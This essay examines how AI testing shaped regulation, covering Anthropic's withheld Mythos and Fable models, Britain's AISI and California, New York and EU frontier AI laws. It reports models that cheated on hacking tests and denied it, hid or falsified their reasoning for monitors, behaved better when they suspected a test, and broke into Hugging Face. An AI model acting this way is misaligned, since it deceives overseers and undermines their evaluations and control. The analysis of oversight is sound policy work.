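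The public had Fable 5 for only three days. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic shut the models down for everyone to ensure compliance. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood someone had shown the government a way around Fable's safeguards. It argued that the method was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

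Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. Before launch, the US government, Britain's AISI and private groups had helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and none had found a method that broadly defeated them. The US government intervened anyway, which counts against the view that tests simply reassure regulators. Anthropic said it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

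The government lifted the order on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards against hacking and cooperate more with officials, according to MeriTalk. Customers got Fable 5 back the next day, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported.

### The length of the delay and what it bought

| Period in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|
| Wide internal use to the April announcement (February 24 to April 7) | 42 |
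| April announcement to the first public release (April 7 to June 9) | 63 |
| Wide internal use to the first public release (February 24 to June 9) | 105 |
| Shutdown after the government order (June 12 to July 1) | 19 |
| April announcement to lasting public access (April 7 to July 1) | 85 |

The best simple figure for how long Anthropic itself restricted the model is 63 days. The government was responsible for the last 19 of the 85 days. Anthropic would have spent some of the 42 days before the announcement finishing the model anyway.

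Testing probably caused less than 63 days of delay, because Mythos Preview was also expensive to run. Anthropic planned to charge partners $25 per million input tokens (small chunks of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Fable 5 cost 60% less, at $10 and $50. Anthropic probably needed some time after April 7 to make the model cheap enough for a general release. If it needed five weeks, to take an invented figure, the hacking results delayed the release by only four.

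The hacking abilities themselves have been delayed much longer. Fable 5 did not give the public the abilities that Anthropic's partners had through Mythos Preview. In October, security professionals still had to apply to Anthropic for access, which it now offered in three tiers.

Holding the model back gave defenders time to begin repairs before attackers had similar tools. By June 2, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards.

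However, 10,000 is the number of flaws found, not the number fixed, and Anthropic wrote that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. Some of the repairs would have happened without the restriction, since the partners could have used the model even if it had also been on public sale. The restriction itself helped by keeping attackers from using the model in the meantime. That seems well worth making the public wait nine weeks, though nobody can measure how many attacks it prevented.

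### Models that stay inside the company

Limiting a model's public release does not limit how the company uses it internally. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public learned of the decision to withhold it. They gave it wider access and watched it less closely than earlier models because it seemed more reliable. A separate report, which Anthropic partly redacted, covers the risk that the model might tamper with the systems of the organization using it. Anthropic judged this risk very low, but higher than for previous models.

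Withholding a model is less of a sacrifice than it appears, because the company gives up sales but keeps a powerful research tool. An unreleased Claude model later helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Withholding a model also doesn't remove the danger from internal use. For example, unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face.

By November, many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely, according to the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described models that were far more capable than anything on sale and had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote misleading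 versions of it for the people monitoring them.

Some employees thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The companies were also debating whether to keep their best future models for internal use and sell products built with them to the public. Several employees feared that executives would put profits first.

These sources were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. But there were many of them, and neither company denied the main point in the responses Mills reported. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, but that would not address employees' fears about models the company never releases.

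Anthropic's spokesperson said more directly that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. A delay at that stage would restrict internal use as well as sales, but outsiders have only the company's statement as evidence of the delay and do not know how long it lasted.

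## Britain's AI Security Institute and the law that was promised

Outsiders can examine a model inside a company only if the company or a law gives them access, and Britain has relied on companies to agree. The AI Security Institute describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security, yet in early December 2026 Britain still had no statute on frontier AI. We would expect strong testing and no law if testing had mainly reassured regulators. But ministers may have had other reasons not to legislate, so we need to look at what they said each time they delayed a law.

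### Testing "instead" of regulation

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute in October 2023, a week before Britain's AI Safety Summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he warned that AI could help terrorists make weapons and that humanity might lose control of it. He said that the only people testing it for safety were the companies building it, and that the country should not rely on "them marking their own homework".

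Sunak nevertheless said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because the government believed in encouraging innovation and because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Instead, he said, the government was building the ability to test models itself. It had already put £100 million into a taskforce, and the new institute would test new types of AI for everything from bias to the most extreme risks.

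This is unusually direct evidence for the reassurance account, because a head of government offered testing in place of a law and told the public that it should have "peace of mind". The AI Security Institute may have made Britain's light-touch policy easier to defend, but it cannot have caused it. Britain had already chosen that approach in March 2023, out of enthusiasm for AI's economic opportunities, as the Institute for Government, a London research group, noted at the time.

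The business lobby group CBI (2023) welcomed the decision not to rush to regulate. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre replied that Sunak did not trust companies to mark their own homework but seemed content to let them continue. That was a little unfair, since the institute would also test the companies' models, but the companies would still decide how to respond to poor results.

### Access by invitation

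Sunak said the leading companies had already trusted Britain with "privileged access" to their models, but in April 2024 Politico reported that most of them had still not let the institute test their models before release.

Access improved after that, although AISI still tested some models late, like Gemini 2.5 Pro, or in a hurry, like Claude Sonnet 4.5. In September 2026 it lost its early access for 17 days. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), the White House had asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Outside testers often get only days with a model, so a 17-day gap could cover the entire testing period before a launch. AISI could not prevent this because it has no legal power to make a company share a model.

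In November, a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), called AISI's work invaluable but pointed out that AISI is not a regulator. It concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. Better access would not solve the problem of inaction after such a disagreement.

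One risk of a British frontier AI law is that companies that dislike it could sell their models elsewhere first, since most leading developers are American or Chinese. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites GovAI research that found companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. Smith blames regulation, but Britain had no frontier AI law, so its 7% must have had other causes, such as other regulations or the companies' own priorities. The EU has such a law, and its figure is only four percentage points higher. This suggests that customers would lose some early access under a British law, but probably not much.

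### The bill that kept slipping

The Labour Party won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. In that month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, the new government said it would seek to legislate for such rules, but it did not list a bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, promised a bill within the next year.

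The Guardian reported that Labour originally planned a short bill that would have required companies to hand over their models to AISI for testing, and that it was delayed twice in 2025. Ministers publicly gave their reasons for what happened in 2026.

| Date | What happened | Reasons given or reported | Did they include AISI's work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | The bill slipped to the summer at the earliest | Labour sources said ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration and keep Britain attractive to AI companies | No |
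| June 2025 | The bill slipped by at least another year | Kyle wanted a "comprehensive" bill that also covered copyright | No |
| September 2026 | The AI minister rejected doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill" | Britain lacks the infrastructure to build superintelligence, and copyright law already forbids training a frontier model | No |
| October 2026 | The government proposed AI powers within a cybersecurity bill | Law matters, but so do expert institutions | Yes, in part |

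If AISI had prevented the bill in 2025, we would expect ministers or their aides to have said that the existing tests were enough, but the reported reasons don't mention this. The original bill would have strengthened AISI by making access compulsory, so the institute influenced the bill's contents but did not get it passed. Ministers may still have felt less urgency because a capable team was already at work, and nobody would necessarily have said so, even in private.

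American policy is the most convincing explanation for the first delay. Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025, and in February Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. The government's bitter dispute with the House of Lords over copyright and AI companies' use of creative work explains less. It was a good reason to delay a copyright bill, but the government could have passed the short testing bill separately. Its decision to combine them suggests that it did not consider testing urgent, and its hopes for growth and investment gave it a reason to wait.

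The reasons given in 2026 were weaker. In *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026), the lawyer John Buyers says that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "overstating the position". A company that trains a model on unlicensed work risks a lawsuit from the owners, but it isn't banned from doing so. Copyright offers little protection against models trained abroad. When the photo agency Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. A shortage of British data centers doesn't protect people in Britain either, since they can use a model built in California.

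Pressure for a law was growing by then. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

In October, Narayan came closest to offering AISI as an alternative to law. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he recalled that early laws protecting children in factories had achieved little until Britain created a factory inspectorate in 1833. He concluded that governments need expert institutions as well as laws. That is true, but the 1833 act also gave the inspectors a legal right to enter the mills, whereas AISI has to be invited. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published the same day, Narayan told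 companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, but he had no statutory power to make them comply.

#### Powers in a cybersecurity bill

Narayan had also promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and on October 19 the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and energy. Smith, who opposes the amendment, says it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refuse. It could reach, for example, a developer whose model an energy company relied on. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a more modest measure that would help the government learn how AI security incidents happen, with detailed rules to follow after consultation.

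The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, and the bill was still going through Parliament four days later, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). If it passes, Britain may get some power to require tests, at least for models that essential services depend on, but this would still fall short of the 2024 promise. A month after the amendment appeared, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including no statutory access to models and no power to halt their deployment.

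### What AISI found

The AI Security Institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its Frontier AI Trends Report. Between two generations of models, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold improvement. But they found some way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

AISI also had to keep revising its estimates of how fast AI hacking ability was growing. In November 2025 it estimated that this ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. The revision matters a good deal for planning defenses, because doubling every eight months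 means growth of about 2.8 times in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months means about 5.9 times.

The AI Security Institute's test of Mythos Preview is probably the best example of what a government tester can add. Some people suspected Anthropic of a publicity stunt, but the institute had nothing to sell. It reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. In these tasks, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

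AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, because the simulated network had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The model failed on a simulated industrial system, but this was not very reassuring because it got stuck in the office computers before reaching the industrial equipment. A newer version of Mythos later completed all of AISI's attack simulations.

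High scores can also mislead. In July 2026, AISI reported that all five frontier models it had checked for cheating on hacking tasks had cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Cheating can make a model look better at the intended task than it is, although finding a way to cheat may take skill.

That month one of AISI's own tests also went wrong, when a model acted on the real internet in ways the testers had not intended. AISI stopped the relevant work, investigated, published its findings and began tightening its security. The incident showed that government testing carries its own risks, though it did not make AISI's earlier results less accurate.

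### Models that recognize tests

On December 2, 2026, AISI published findings that make its own work harder to interpret. Developers often monitor an AI model by having another model read its actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that make this possible during AISI's tests of unreleased models. Many of them were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it would misbehave.

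A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and even if it does believe it, it might behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic's audits suggest that the suspicion sometimes affects what a model does. In 43% of audit transcripts, the company's reviewers linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic barely estimated how this awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction.

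A small experiment gives some idea of how large the effect could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of the same model, in a situation designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt also said that the situation was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and a single artificial situation may not be typical.

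Suppose, as an invented example, that a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it thinks nobody is testing it, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspected nothing, it would almost certainly misbehave at least once in 100 test cases. But if it suspects a test in 96 of them, the chance that it misbehaves at least once in the other four is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The testers would report finding nothing wrong about two times in three.

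This is close to the worst case. If suspicion made no difference to behavior, 100 clean results would be as informative as before. The model might also suspect a test just as often in ordinary use, in which case it would behave well there too. The 96% figure alone is therefore not enough to judge how much confidence to lose. Testers would also need to know how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use and how that suspicion changes its behavior.

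Tests of ability are less vulnerable to models recognizing that they are being tested, at least when the tests find a dangerous capability. Mythos Preview could not have taken over AISI's simulated network without the skill to do so, whether or not it recognized the test. A low score is harder to trust, because a model that recognizes a test might deliberately do badly. So a minister can still largely trust alarming capability results, but should give reassuring ones less weight than in 2023.

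### Who used the evidence

Developers used AISI's findings to repair their safeguards. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Companies rarely describe individual cases, but Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that AISI and its American counterpart had found a universal jailbreak while testing Anthropic's filters, which the company then redesigned. Because the testers had worked on prototypes, Anthropic made at least some of the improvements before customers used the filters. OpenAI said the same month that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and that some of the reports had led to fixes.

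We have only the companies' word for how much changed, and neither said that AISI had delayed a launch. Still, outsiders created real friction by making the companies do extra engineering. Without them, the companies would probably have released weaker safeguards or found the flaws later.

Other governments use AISI's work too. Several national institutes run tests with its free software, Inspect, and in May 2026 AISI agreed to share research findings with its Australian counterpart. In his 2023 speech, Sunak also proposed an international panel of experts, inspired by the one on climate change, to report on the science of AI. This became the International AI Safety Report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and AISI provides the secretariat. The report gives governments a common account of the evidence but makes no policy recommendations, so a government can endorse it without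 committing to any policy.

In Parliament, ministers have used AISI's results mainly to justify spending and security work. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement of September 7, the minister cited AISI's figures on hacking and described the summer's incidents. He pointed to the cybersecurity bill and to £115 million for work on AI biosecurity and on responding to incidents involving AI agents, but announced no frontier AI bill. He also said AISI would supply evidence for possible changes to the cybersecurity rules. AISI's work may therefore have influenced the October amendment, although the summer's incidents probably mattered more.

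AISI's influence was clearest on November 30, when Burnham appeared before a committee of senior MPs. One of them, Liam Byrne, whose own committee had produced the November report, published a transcript, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham read from a letter that AISI had sent him the day before. In it, AISI warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but stressed that it remained highly uncertain. Burnham called for human control over AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and efforts to direct AI toward good uses.

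The prime minister cited specific findings from AISI, a government tester, as a reason to do more, as the friction account predicts. He said his intervention had come partly from the institute, which he credited Sunak with founding. He also mentioned conversations with AI companies and other leaders, and said that organizations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He presented his principles as the start of an international conversation, which Britain would lead during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies.

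## From voluntary tests to legal duties in California, New York and the European Union

California's legislature passed a frontier AI bill in August 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The state enacted a milder law a year later. New York, Illinois and the European Union now also require developers to do some of what they used to do voluntarily. These places have legal texts to compare, and companies wrote to legislators about them, so it is easier there than in Britain to tell whether voluntary testing weakened the law or supplied its content.

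### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million of computing power to train. No such model was known to exist in June 2024, according to an analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024).

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut down every copy it controlled, and write a "safety and security protocol", which was much like a scaling policy and had to name the tests the developer would rely on. Before using or releasing the model, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not have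 released the model.

That last rule is the kind of law the ControlAI adviser says testing lacks, one under which a bad result stops a launch. The rule was weaker than a licensing system, because the developer would have made the first judgment and the state would have had to go to court to challenge it. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation".

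Voluntary testing helped Wiener's case at this stage. The committee told legislators that the bill's requirements were not onerous, partly because the risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers "already claim to implement". As the friction account describes, legislators treated company practice as proof that a duty was feasible.

In August, Wiener accepted several changes that the industry wanted. According to Bustamante's summary for the European Audiovisual Observatory, Wiener dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and the penalty for perjury. The Assembly then passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

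### What the companies told legislators

If testing had prevented SB 1047 from becoming law, we would expect opponents to have said that existing tests made the bill unnecessary. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led a business coalition against the bill, came closest to saying this. Its *Floor Alert* (2024) urged legislators to support a national approach, and said this was why many of its members had signed the White House's voluntary commitments. It added that the federal government was already acting, and cited draft guidance from the US AI Safety Institute.

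After the bill passed, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked the governor for a veto. It said it would support "doing something similar in California", by executive order or by a bill the following year, perhaps building on the institute's standards. So the coalition presented voluntary commitments and government testing guidance as a better route than this bill, but only in a few sentences of letters that were mostly about liability, shutdown requirements, checks on cloud computing customers and the danger of driving companies out of California.

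OpenAI (2024) also mentioned the White House commitments on "AI safety and evaluations" in a list of federal and international efforts. It mainly argued that weapons risks are a matter of national security, which the federal government has the expertise to handle, and that separate state laws would slow innovation. Wiener replied that the company had not criticized a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). OpenAI could easily have argued in this letter that its own tests made the bill redundant, but it did not.

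Google warned that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI (quoted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill*, 2024). Meta argued almost the opposite of the claim that testing reassures regulators. It said there were "no existing benchmarks" for the kind of safety testing the bill contemplated, and that industry and governments were still working out which ones to use (Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*).

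Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, made the same objection at greater length in a letter published by the House Science Committee (2024). She called standards, benchmarks and evaluations "significantly underdeveloped". She wrote that developers had no standardized test for determining with confidence whether a model could cause a critical harm, yet the bill would make them liable on the basis of guidance that did not exist.

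Meta's position was a little awkward, because it had promised the White House a year earlier that it would test its models. But it wasn't contradictory, since a company can sincerely promise to try an immature method and still not want to be sued over the result. The weakness of testing matters for the reassurance account because it was one of Meta's and Lofgren's arguments against the bill, and they could not have used it if the science had been stronger.

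#### Anthropic's counterproposal

Anthropic relied on its own testing experience more than any other company. In July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told a committee chair that it had applied its scaling policy to two major launches and found it effective and a reasonable burden. It did not conclude that a law was unnecessary. It wrote that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, and proposed a different law with three parts:

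- Developers would have to write and publish a safety plan, but the state would not prescribe or enforce its contents.
- Before any harm occurred, the state would mostly enforce honesty, by making sure that companies published their plans and did not misrepresent whether they followed them.
- If a catastrophe happened and a poor plan had materially contributed to it, the developer would share the liability.

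Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best practices, so fixed rules might lock in bad ones. When it first applied its own policy, it had found many ambiguities, even though its leaders had spent months drafting it. The argument is reasonable, but it also suits a company that would rather not have the state check its work.

Wiener adopted many, but not all, of Anthropic's proposed changes. In August, Anthropic (2024) told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", although it was not certain. It also wrote that under voluntary testing, nothing stopped companies from making misleading statements about their test results, and the public had no way to verify them.

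### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

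Newsom wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted", with clear and enforceable consequences, and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He never wrote that voluntary testing was enough. But he named the US AI Safety Institute, which was developing guidance on national security risks, as an example of the expert work that should inform policy. The institute's existence therefore helped forestall regulation in a mild way, by giving him a respectable reason to wait.

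Newsom probably would not have signed SB 1047 even if the institute had not existed. His first objection did not depend on it, and he began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Eight of the state's representatives in Congress had taken the unusual step of intervening against a state bill (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Newsom chose the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who ran an AI startup and had been a vocal opponent of SB 1047, for the task force that would advise on a replacement (Fortune, 2024).

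There is also good reason to doubt that model size was his real concern. SB 53, which he signed a year later, starts at the same threshold of 10^26 calculations, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. If SB 1047 gave a false sense of security by ignoring smaller models, so does SB 53. The new law differed in how much it demanded of the companies it covered.

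Wiener responded to the veto by saying that industry's voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". He evidently saw them as competing with his bill. But the reassurance account requires direct evidence that a decision-maker gave up on the bill because companies were already testing, and neither the letters nor the veto message contains any.

### What survived in SB 53

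In June 2025, Newsom's task force published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Senator Scott Wiener already had a narrower bill under way, and in July he rewrote it as a transparency requirement based on the report, according to his announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill in September.

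| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Written before training and published with redactions. The developer must take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Published. The developer largely decides what it promises, but must then follow it |
| Testing | Assess each model before use or release. No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Publish a summary of risk assessments with each new frontier model. No general ban on release |
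| Outside audits | Every year from 2026, though the developer may ignore the recommendations | None. The developer reports how far it used outside evaluators |
| Power to shut a model down | The developer must be able to switch off every copy it controls | No such duty |
| Liability | Courts may consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the developer took reasonable care | No new rule |
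| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for repeat violations, but only after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no harm required |

If the computing power for a model cost $1 billion, a first violation of SB 1047 could have brought its developer a $100 million fine, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53. But California can fine a company under SB 53 just for misdescribing its tests, while the larger fines in SB 1047 would have applied only after something had gone badly wrong.

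SB 53 also requires large developers to regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, something most companies were not doing in 2025. This may prove to be one of the law's more useful parts, given how long Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview before the public heard of it.

California ended up without the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the audits, the shutdown requirement or the liability rule. Testing practice partly explains this. Few outside bodies could audit a frontier developer in 2025, so a legislator might reasonably have worried that compulsory audits would be done badly.

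But this doesn't explain why the ban on risky releases was dropped. Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised in their scaling policies to withhold models that were too dangerous for their safeguards, so the ban should have been among the easiest duties in SB 1047 to base on existing practice. Companies were willing to make the promise as long as they could withdraw it, but when SB 1047 would have let courts enforce it, OpenAI opposed the bill and Anthropic asked for most enforcement to wait until after a disaster.

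Lobbying and the governor's veto are better explanations. According to Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, tech industry lobbying weakened SB 53 in the legislature, removing safety and liability provisions. Wiener also knew by then that Newsom would veto a law he considered too burdensome. Newsom said the law "does a little, not enough".

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is not surprising, since the law closely follows the first two parts of the company's July 2024 proposal. It gives developers 15 days to report incidents, as Anthropic had requested in place of 72 hours, although California may not have taken that figure from Anthropic, because the European Union also uses it for some incidents. The law omits the third part of the proposal, liability after a catastrophe, and in that respect requires less of developers than Anthropic had proposed.

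### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. That version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations.

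The final version still goes further than California's law. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and New York is setting up an office in its financial regulator to oversee the developers. An office with its own staff could matter more than the deadline, because someone has to read the safety plans closely to notice when a company breaks one.

Two legislatures voted to ban dangerous releases, and in both states the governor had the ban removed. It is hard to blame testing for this, because the companies' tests were already public knowledge and legislators still voted for the bans.

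Illinois has since enacted a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank that generally favors free markets, says all three state laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI considers this the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Anthropic made the same argument in 2024, but added that stricter rules might make sense once best practices were better established, in as little as two or three years, which could mean about now.

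### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, is the fullest assessment of California's SB 53 so far. In the paper's account, legislators may entrench bad policies if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is a response to this dilemma and is supposed to produce the evidence for better laws later. It relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the results, while giving government bodies some power to check.

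A year after the law passed, California was trusting companies more than it was checking them. Singer and colleagues listed basic questions the state still had to settle, such as which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the safety plans should be, and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. They concluded that the state needed stronger arrangements to evaluate models and more information about serious incidents.

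ARI, an advocacy group for AI regulation, had predicted the problem with checking compliance in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It pointed out that the law holds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to find out whether they keep them, so the attorney general would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers' tips and his own suspicions. According to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), late amendments narrowed the law's protection for whistleblowers, so tips may be scarcer than legislators intended.

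#### The incident that did not count

According to Pho, California said that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. Under the statute, a loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer is also reportable, but only if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

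Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill. SB 1047 might well have covered the break-in. As the Assembly committee described it in June 2024, a developer would have had to report a model acting autonomously without a user's request, or a critical failure of the controls on it, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The developer would have had three days to report. OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed whether the break-in demonstrably increased that risk, but they would have had a much harder argument to make.

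The public learned about the incident anyway because OpenAI announced it. OpenAI deserves credit for that, but in the law's first big test, California still depended on the kind of voluntary disclosure the law was meant to replace.

#### The price of a precise promise

SB 53 also gives companies a reason to make vague promises. Suppose one developer publishes a plan to pause any launch if its model scores above 50% on a particular hacking test, while another says it "may consider" a delay if the results are concerning. Both models score 60%, and both companies launch on schedule. California can fine the first company for breaking its plan, but not the second, which never committed to a delay.

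Stelling and colleagues found plenty of the second kind of language in the 2025 plans, and noted that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. They also noted that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so the whole industry could lower its standards together without any company breaking its own plan.

SB 53 also lets a company change its promises, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause. It published a long justification, so the law may have made the change more transparent, but it did not make the commitment harder to drop.

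In August 2026, California legislators passed a bill to set up independent organizations that could check companies' safety claims under a voluntary framework, according to Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks*. De Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* describes a related scheme for certifying AI auditors, with a registry that need not be fully running until January 2029. If models keep changing as fast as they have over the past three years, the ones those auditors examine will have little in common with today's.

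### From one article to a code in the European Union

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act included no special duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators added these duties while negotiating the final text in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared and developers began publishing the results of dangerous capability tests.

That autumn, France, Germany and Italy tried to use voluntary practice to avoid a law, which fits the reassurance account better than anything in California. They proposed that developers of these models regulate themselves through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. All three wanted to protect European AI companies from heavy rules. They lost the argument, and the Act that took effect in August 2024 contains binding duties.

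The Act's testing duty is only a few lines long. A developer whose model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training used more than 10^25 calculations, must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act doesn't specify which tests to run, how long they should take or what result would be unacceptable.

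The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies much of this detail. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants, including the companies. Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply either way, and a company that does not sign has to find another way to show that it complies.

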